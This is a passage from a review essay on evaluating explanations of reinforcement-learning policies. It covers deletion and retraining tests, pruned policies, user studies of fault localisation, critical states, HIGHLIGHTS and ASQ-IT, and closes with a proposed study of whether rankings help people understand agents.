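In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise. They train a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, then use this one surrogate to test every explanation. The extra training never uses the explanations, so the surrogate can't learn to exploit clues in them. The test also deletes only a random portion of the pixels being tested, and never more than was missing from the training inputs.

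To check the method, they took a good explanation from Grad-CAM, a common technique for highlighting regions of an image, and added increasing amounts of noise. This gave them six explanations in a known order of quality. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on two sets of small photographs when it deleted the top-ranked pixels. A score of 1 means the order is correct, and −1 means it is exactly reversed.

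| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| Remove and retrain | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All three tests recovered the correct order on both sets when they kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted pixels only from the rest. Keeping the top-ranked parts, as the pruning test does, may therefore make a test less vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. But it does not eliminate the vulnerability. On sensor data from boilers, the scores were 0.22 for deletion without retraining, 0.36 for remove and retrain, and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

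The surrogate is still a different model from the one being explained. Hase and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method for this reason, because explanations that are faithful to an evaluation model may not be faithful to the original model.

### From pixels to decisions

When an agent takes a default action, it reaches a state that the environment can produce, whereas a photograph with 90% of its pixels missing, shown to a classifier, is an artefact of the test. A robot that someone bumps off course may end up in the same state. If the policy fails there, the failure reflects how the policy itself behaves, which is sometimes worth knowing.

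Retraining would hide that fact. Suppose the experimenter fixes the restored states K and the default, then trains the agent to act as well as possible in K. With perfect training, the reward would be

$$J_{\text{retrained}}(K) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'_K)$$

where π′ ranges over all policies, and $\pi'_K$ follows π′ in K and takes the default elsewhere. The original policy π does not appear. It affects the result only through the ranking that selected K. Without retraining, the test measures how far this policy depends on its decisions. With retraining, it measures how few decisions the task needs.

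Tests with and without retraining can give very different results. A policy might take a long way round a wall, turning several corners, when a shorter route has only one. The test without retraining shows that the agent needs its decisions at all of those corners. After retraining, a ranking that listed the states on the short route would do better, even though the original agent never visits those states. Like the rule that always names the first pixel, this ranking would have an excellent curve but explain the policy poorly.

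Retraining would also hide badly ordered rankings. In the earlier two-state example, restoring A first gave rewards of 4, 0 and 10. A retrained agent with control only at A would learn to exit for 4 points, so the curve would become 4, 4, 10, the same as for the other order. In general, if the agent is perfectly retrained at each step, the curve never falls as long as the agent can choose the default action in each newly restored state.

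### Agents that learn when to act

Some researchers train agents from the start to leave most steps to a default. The subtitle of *Lazy-MDPs* (2022) presents "learning when to act" as a step towards interpretable reinforcement learning. The LazyMDP score, which Cheng and colleagues used as a baseline, is named after this paper.

*Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) introduces LICRA, a method for tasks in which every action has a cost, such as fuel or a transaction fee. One learned component proposes an action and another decides whether to carry it out. The resulting agent acts in a chosen set of states and does nothing in the others, so it has the same form as a pruned policy whose default is to do nothing. But LICRA learns the set of states and the actions together.

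The table compares average final scores, with the costs of acting already deducted. SAC and PPO are standard training algorithms.

| Task | Algorithm | Standard agent | LICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | SAC | 61.20 | 98.03 |
| Spacecraft landing | PPO | 49.77 | 58.84 |
| Motorway driving | SAC | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Motorway driving | PPO | 0.24 | 2.63 |
| Investment portfolio | PPO | 19.60 | 26.40 |

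The standard agents could also choose to do nothing, so the gains suggest that it helps to learn separately when to act. The SAC comparison is less direct because LICRA used SAC only to decide when to act and used PPO to choose the actions. Mguni and colleagues trained each agent separately rather than scoring one policy before and after pruning, so the results don't show which decisions a standard agent could have done without.

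The states in which LICRA acts also depend on the cost of acting. When Mguni and colleagues raised the fixed cost of each action in a one-lane driving task, the agent prioritized the stretch of road where driving too slowly brought the largest penalty. They also describe a version that limits the number of actions. Training it with different limits would show directly how much reward the task allows at each limit.

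### SPAR: a robot policy before and after further training

In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) prune the network inside a robot policy rather than the policy's decisions, but their results show how much performance a pruned policy can regain through training. The policy, π0.5, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They shrank its language model from 2.34 billion parameters to as few as 0.09 billion, trained the smaller policy on demonstrations, and then improved it with reinforcement learning in simulation.

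The table gives success rates in per cent on standard simulated tasks and on versions with disturbances such as a moved camera or reworded instructions. "Before" and "after" mean before and after reinforcement learning.

| Language model parameters | Standard, before | Standard, after | Disturbed, before | Disturbed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 billion (unpruned) | 96.80 | 97.70 | 83.98 | 84.45 |
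| 0.74 billion | 95.90 | 97.80 | 72.68 | 78.20 |
| 0.41 billion | 92.30 | 96.50 | 59.35 | 66.29 |
| 0.09 billion | 84.55 | 93.45 | 47.46 | 56.81 |

On the standard tasks, the smallest policy gained 8.9 percentage points from reinforcement learning and finished 4.25 points behind the unpruned policy given the same extra training. The scores before reinforcement learning already include the training on demonstrations, so they don't show the effect of pruning alone. Jabbour and colleagues' results for a walking robot show that effect, but for a different policy and a different kind of pruning.

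After reinforcement learning, the 0.74-billion-parameter policy matched the unpruned policy on the standard tasks but was still 6.25 points behind on the disturbed ones. A pruned policy that recovers its reward through training may therefore not behave like the original. The results show that a much smaller network can learn the standard tasks, but the original network may still have used the parts that Zheng, Fang and colleagues removed.

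### Designs between the two

Pouget and colleagues suggest using the original policy in unranked states. This needs no training, but the original policy may act badly there too. Some off-distribution states are also ranked, and the default would still be used in those. A stricter version would log the states that the unaltered policy visits and use the default only in them. A good curve would then show that the agent can do without some of its usual decisions, provided the original policy takes over in any state outside the log.

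An experimenter could also limit deletions, as F-Fidelity does, by using the default in only a random fifth of the low-ranked states and comparing the loss of reward with that from a random fifth of the high-ranked states. The agent would stay closer to its usual course. But the result would show which decisions matter when most others are kept, and would no longer show that a small set is enough. The test would also favour fault localisation, because most of that method's mutant runs replace decisions at the same rate.

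Training the policy under random defaults would correspond to Hase and colleagues' remedy. The default would replace the agent's choice in a random set of states, with the share varying from almost none to almost all, so that the agent learned to cope with every degree of pruning. A loss of reward would then depend less on how the agent happens to act in unfamiliar states. However, the agent might learn different behaviour, such as keeping well away from lava in case a random action pushed it in. The curve would then explain the retrained policy, and could explain the original only to the extent that the two act alike.

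The original policy could instead stay fixed while a second agent learns to recover from the states that default actions lead to. The second agent's average return would estimate $Q^*$, which would make it possible to separate the loss due to the removed decisions from the loss due to the original policy's poor recovery. The test would still be about the original policy, but it would require training another agent. If that agent learned badly, the estimate of $Q^*$ would be too low, and too much of the loss would be attributed to the removed decisions.

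## Whether the ranking helps people understand the policy

An experimenter can draw a recovery curve, with or without retraining, and never show the ranking to anyone. Testing whether the ranking helps people requires giving it to them along with a task. Pouget and colleagues say such a study was out of scope for their paper, and Levin and Chockler don't include one either. The closest evidence comes from programmers who used the same kind of ranking to find bugs, and from people who watched agents act in states that other methods had picked as important.

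### What programmers do with a ranked list

Pouget and colleagues defend their ranking by citing research on debugging, which they acknowledge is mixed. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso questioned the assumption that a programmer who looks at a faulty statement in isolation will understand the fault and be able to fix it. They ran two user studies. According to *Automated Debugging* (2021), ISSTA's notice of a prize the paper later won, the results gave evidence that several assumptions behind debugging tools did not hold in practice. One of these is that programmers go through a tool's ranked list in order, and Pouget and colleagues accept that they typically don't. However, the participants in the studies were all students, and they worked on only two bugs in two small programs.

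Pouget and colleagues put more weight on a later study, in which professionals debugged real faults from large systems. Rankings saved them a substantial and statistically significant amount of time, and even mediocre rankings helped. But *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, also from 2016, reports an experiment with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks in which fault localisation tended not to make debugging more efficient. Pouget and colleagues don't discuss that result.

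How the programmer uses the ranking may matter as much as its accuracy. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Enlightened Debugging*, built an interactive tool that updates its suggestions based on the programmer's feedback. In a study with 24 participants and four faults, people found more faults with the tool than without it, and found them faster. That comparison doesn't show whether the tool would help more than a plain ranked list.

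### From program lines to policy states

A person who looks at a top-ranked state sees only a situation and an action. The network's weights determine the action, so there is no line of code to correct, whereas a programmer who finds a faulty line can read it, change it and rerun the failing test. Even for ordinary programs, *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* doubts that developers can recognise faulty code without some explanation of its context.

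A debugging tool ranks whatever accompanies failure highest. The reversed formulas instead favor decisions that accompany success, so faults end up near the bottom of the list. Suppose a policy makes a bad choice in one state, where the default of repeating the previous action would have worked better. Mutant runs pass more often when the default replaces that choice, so the state ranks low. Pruning then hides the fault, because it removes low-ranked decisions first. Someone looking for faults should read the list from the bottom or use the formulas in their original form.

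The top of the list may still show what the policy gets right, and a person who knows the task may notice that something essential is missing. But the debugging studies tested a different use, in which people read from the top to find what was wrong.

### Critical states and when to take control

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a few important states helps people supervise an agent. They called a state critical if the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the average one, which LazyMDP also uses, exceeded a threshold.

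Their main study had 60 participants and two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Each participant saw both policies in one of three ways: acting in ten critical states, acting in random states, or driving for one minute. They then looked at new traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy.

People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

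The two policies performed similarly on average, with the better one crashing once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. A small selection of states therefore helped people respond to a difference that the crash rate barely showed. The analysis combined seven situations, though, so it doesn't show that people took control in the ones where the worse policy would have failed.

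It is also uncertain whether a fault-localisation ranking would have the same effect. Huang and colleagues selected states by the policy's own value estimates, which can be wrong. In at least two of the states selected for the worse policy, the choice of action was not really urgent, and a careful viewer could take that as a warning. Fault localisation scores a state by what happens when the action changes, so it would tend to rank those states low, and the viewer would probably never see them.

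In an earlier study in the same paper, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people, divided among six conditions, either a set of critical states from the game Pong or just the policy's win rate. Some of the sets contained a deliberate error. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the policy taking a wrong action, but it did not fall significantly when a set left out one of the two important kinds of situation. Participants who saw the incomplete set did show a weak tendency to take control more often. A ranking that omits necessary decisions may therefore look complete to readers.

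### Searching for a fault among important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, is the best-known method for summarising an agent's behaviour. According to Saulières, it uses the agent's value estimates to pick important states, then shows each one with the steps before and after it. Later papers credit it with helping people assess agents.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, tested the ranking on a harder task. They built a driving agent with a planted fault. When the car was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, a second policy, built to crash the car, took over. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Five could watch 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips, sorted by importance. The other eight used ASQ-IT, which let them ask for clips that matched a description, such as "starts in lane 2 and ends in lane 4".

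All the students first guessed at the trigger from two example videos, then checked their guesses with their system. Amitai and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3.

| | First guess, average | Final answer, average | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses but gave worse final answers. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general one. The group watched more videos on average than the ASQ-IT group (47 against 30), but couldn't choose which situations to see. One participant said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". Participants also complained that the clips tended to show moments close to a crash but not always what caused it.

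Five people are too few for firm conclusions, and the ASQ-IT paper's lead author conducted the interviews. But other rankings would probably present the same difficulty, because a person testing a suspected trigger needs to see cases where it is present and the fault doesn't follow. Such cases may look unimportant, so a short list of top-ranked decisions would leave many of them out. The complete set of scores would be more useful if people could search it by situation.

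### Telling agents apart

Guo and colleagues ran a small user study of EDGE, their method for ranking time steps. Thirty participants watched episodes from two agents in the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, one well trained and one overfitted to a single opponent, and had to say which was well trained. Half of the participants saw the time steps EDGE ranked as important, and half saw the output of a saliency method, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect each action.

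Eleven of the 15 people in the EDGE group chose correctly, compared with 10 of 15 in the saliency group. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of roughly 33 points either way, so the result doesn't show that one method worked better than the other. It also doesn't show that either method helped, because no group watched the episodes without an explanation.

Guo and colleagues then asked all 30 participants which method better explained why an agent had won or lost, and 21 chose EDGE. They report a p-value of 0.008, but that is the probability of more than 21 people choosing EDGE by chance. The p-value should also include the probability of exactly 21, which raises it to 0.021. This is still fairly strong evidence of a preference.

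A larger study found a clearer gap between which explanations people preferred and how well they performed with them. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with text summaries that a language model wrote from descriptions of 50 recorded episodes. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. The participants then had to match a summary to the right agent among three short videos. They did better than chance with both formats, but their performance did not differ significantly between formats on any of the three questions.

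The participants' comments suggest that they liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behaviour. One had seen the agent turn at odd moments and wrote, "The summary explains why." The language model had inferred those reasons from the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Experts who watched videos of the agents judged most of the summaries' points correct, with an average score of 0.82 out of 1, but they too could see only behaviour. Readers can be satisfied by a plausible reason even if it doesn't match what happens inside the network.

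A different kind of summary did improve performance in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which asked people questions about how several agents coordinate. People did better with a summary of the agents' joint behaviour than with a chart that set each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. The paper suggests that the chart may mislead because sequences that are likely separately may not be likely together. A list of individually ranked decisions could mislead in a similar way, because it doesn't show which decisions are useful only in combination and which are backups for each other.

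### Whether better scores mean more help

Retained reward can stand in for helpfulness only if rankings with better recovery curves help people more. None of these experiments gave people several rankings of the same policy with different recovery curves, so their evidence on this is indirect.

In the study of professional programmers, even mediocre rankings saved time. This supports Pouget and colleagues' view that their ranking could be useful despite its errors. It also weakens the case for choosing between rankings by their curves, since a clear improvement on a graph may make little difference to a reader.

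Automatic scores can also disagree with each other. Besides their necessity test on the agent, Guo and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on a model that predicts how an episode ends. They kept only the top-ranked steps and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. They found that a method could do well on the predictor test and poorly on the agent test. When two scores rank the same methods differently, at most one of them can match a ranking by how much the methods help people with a given task.

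In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested their saliency maps by adding or removing an image's pixels in order of importance and measuring how the probability of the agent's action changed. Their method beat five others on every such measure in five of six environments. They then showed 63 people its maps for nine decisions, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. But the participants didn't see the other methods' maps or answer questions that would reveal a misunderstanding, so the study can't show whether the higher scores made the maps more helpful.

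An explanation arguably has to be accurate before it can help people, so an automatic score that measures accuracy can reasonably be used as a filter. A ranking that performs no better than a random order on a fair test probably isn't worth showing to people. But retained reward is an imperfect measure of accuracy, and passing the filter doesn't show that people can use the ranking.

### Whether a pruned policy is easier to understand

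Pouget and colleagues call the pruned policies "much easier to understand than the original policies" and consider this an important step towards explainable reinforcement learning.

The claim is most convincing for the nine-decision route. "Keep doing what you did last, except that you start by moving forward, turn right at the corner, and then move forward again" completely describes what the agent does there. A person could remember this description and use it to predict every move.

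For most of the tasks in the experiment, the list of exceptions is far longer. Suppose the mutant runs for an Atari game visited 10,000 abstract states, and the pruned policy kept the original action in 40% of them, which was the median for games where it recovered 90% of the reward. The list would then have 4,000 entries, each a tiny grey picture, and looking at each for five seconds would take about five and a half hours. The default rule wouldn't save the reader much work, since in most of these games the pruned policy followed the original on the great majority of its steps. The reader still has to consult the original network to know what the pruned policy does on those steps.

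In one respect the pruned policy is more complicated than the original, because the "repeat the previous action" rule makes its choice depend on how the agent reached the current state. Predicting its next move requires knowing the state, whether that state is on the list, and what the agent did last.

The list also shows only where a decision matters, not why the policy made it. Suppose one policy turns right at a gap in a wall, and another turns right two squares from the far wall. In a maze where the gap is two squares from the far wall, the turn would rank high for both policies, and their rankings could be identical. Yet the policies would behave differently if the gap moved. A saliency method might reveal the difference, because it examines the features of the state.

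Pouget and colleagues make a more modest defence, arguing that the ranked list would help people identify the most important decisions and that simpler policies can make problems easier to identify. Pruning does give testers a sensible way to locate faults. If a pruned policy still shows a fault, the cause must lie in the restored decisions, the default or the way they combine, so the tester can ignore the decisions that the default replaced. In Breakout, that would exclude 90% of the ranked states. If the fault disappears, the tester can restore decisions in groups until it returns. This can work even if nobody understands the whole pruned policy. It would work less well for faults that depend on several decisions together, or in games where the pruned policy keeps nearly everything the agent uses.

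People may also learn more from the pattern of scores than from the pruned policy. In Pouget and colleagues' MiniGrid heatmap, a reader can see that scores are high at the turns without going through thousands of entries. But that pattern is easy to guess from the rules of the task and the default action, so a study would have to show that the heatmap taught people something they didn't already know.

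A convincing list also carries a risk, and Pouget and colleagues name "incorrectly increasing confidence in a policy" as the main potential harm of their work. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people who had seen critical states were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. They were also better at telling the two policies apart, so their extra trust may have been justified. A poorly chosen list might increase people's trust without helping them tell policies apart.

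### A study that would test it

A useful study would test whether a ranking helps people understand the original policy and, separately, whether one with a better recovery curve helps them more.

The researchers could start with several policies in MiniGrid and a driving task, and plant a fault with a known trigger in each, as Amitai and colleagues did. Some faults should reduce reward, and others should leave it unchanged but still be undesirable, such as driving too close to other cars. A ranking based on reward might help with the first kind but miss the second.

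Every participant would watch the same short recording of the original policy. One group would get no further help. Four groups would each see the same number of additional states, chosen by fault localisation, by visit frequency, at random, or by a ranking with a deliberately poor recovery curve. Another group would watch the pruned policy instead of seeing additional states. Participants would then predict the original policy's action in new states, find the trigger of the fault, and say which of two policies will do better in an unfamiliar maze.

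In the prediction task, people can often be right without understanding the policy, by guessing that it will repeat its previous action. On the nine-decision route, this guess is right on six of the eight steps after the first. The researchers should therefore separately score the steps on which the action changes. They should also include some states that the ranking places low, to see whether people wrongly assume that the original policy takes the default action there.

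Participants should also state how confident they are in each answer. A ranking that makes people more confident without making them more accurate is harmful, but it would count as a success if researchers only asked participants whether the explanation was helpful.

The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 50% to 70%, it would need about 93 people in each group if each person gave one answer, whereas Guo and colleagues had 15.

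Testing whether retained reward predicts helpfulness would also require many rankings, because each ranking provides only one pair of values, the reward it retains and the average performance of the people who saw it. With only two or three rankings, these values could correlate by chance, however many people took part. The researchers should include pairs of rankings that retain the same reward but share few top states. If people did much better with one ranking in a pair than with the other, the difference would come from something the recovery curve doesn't measure.
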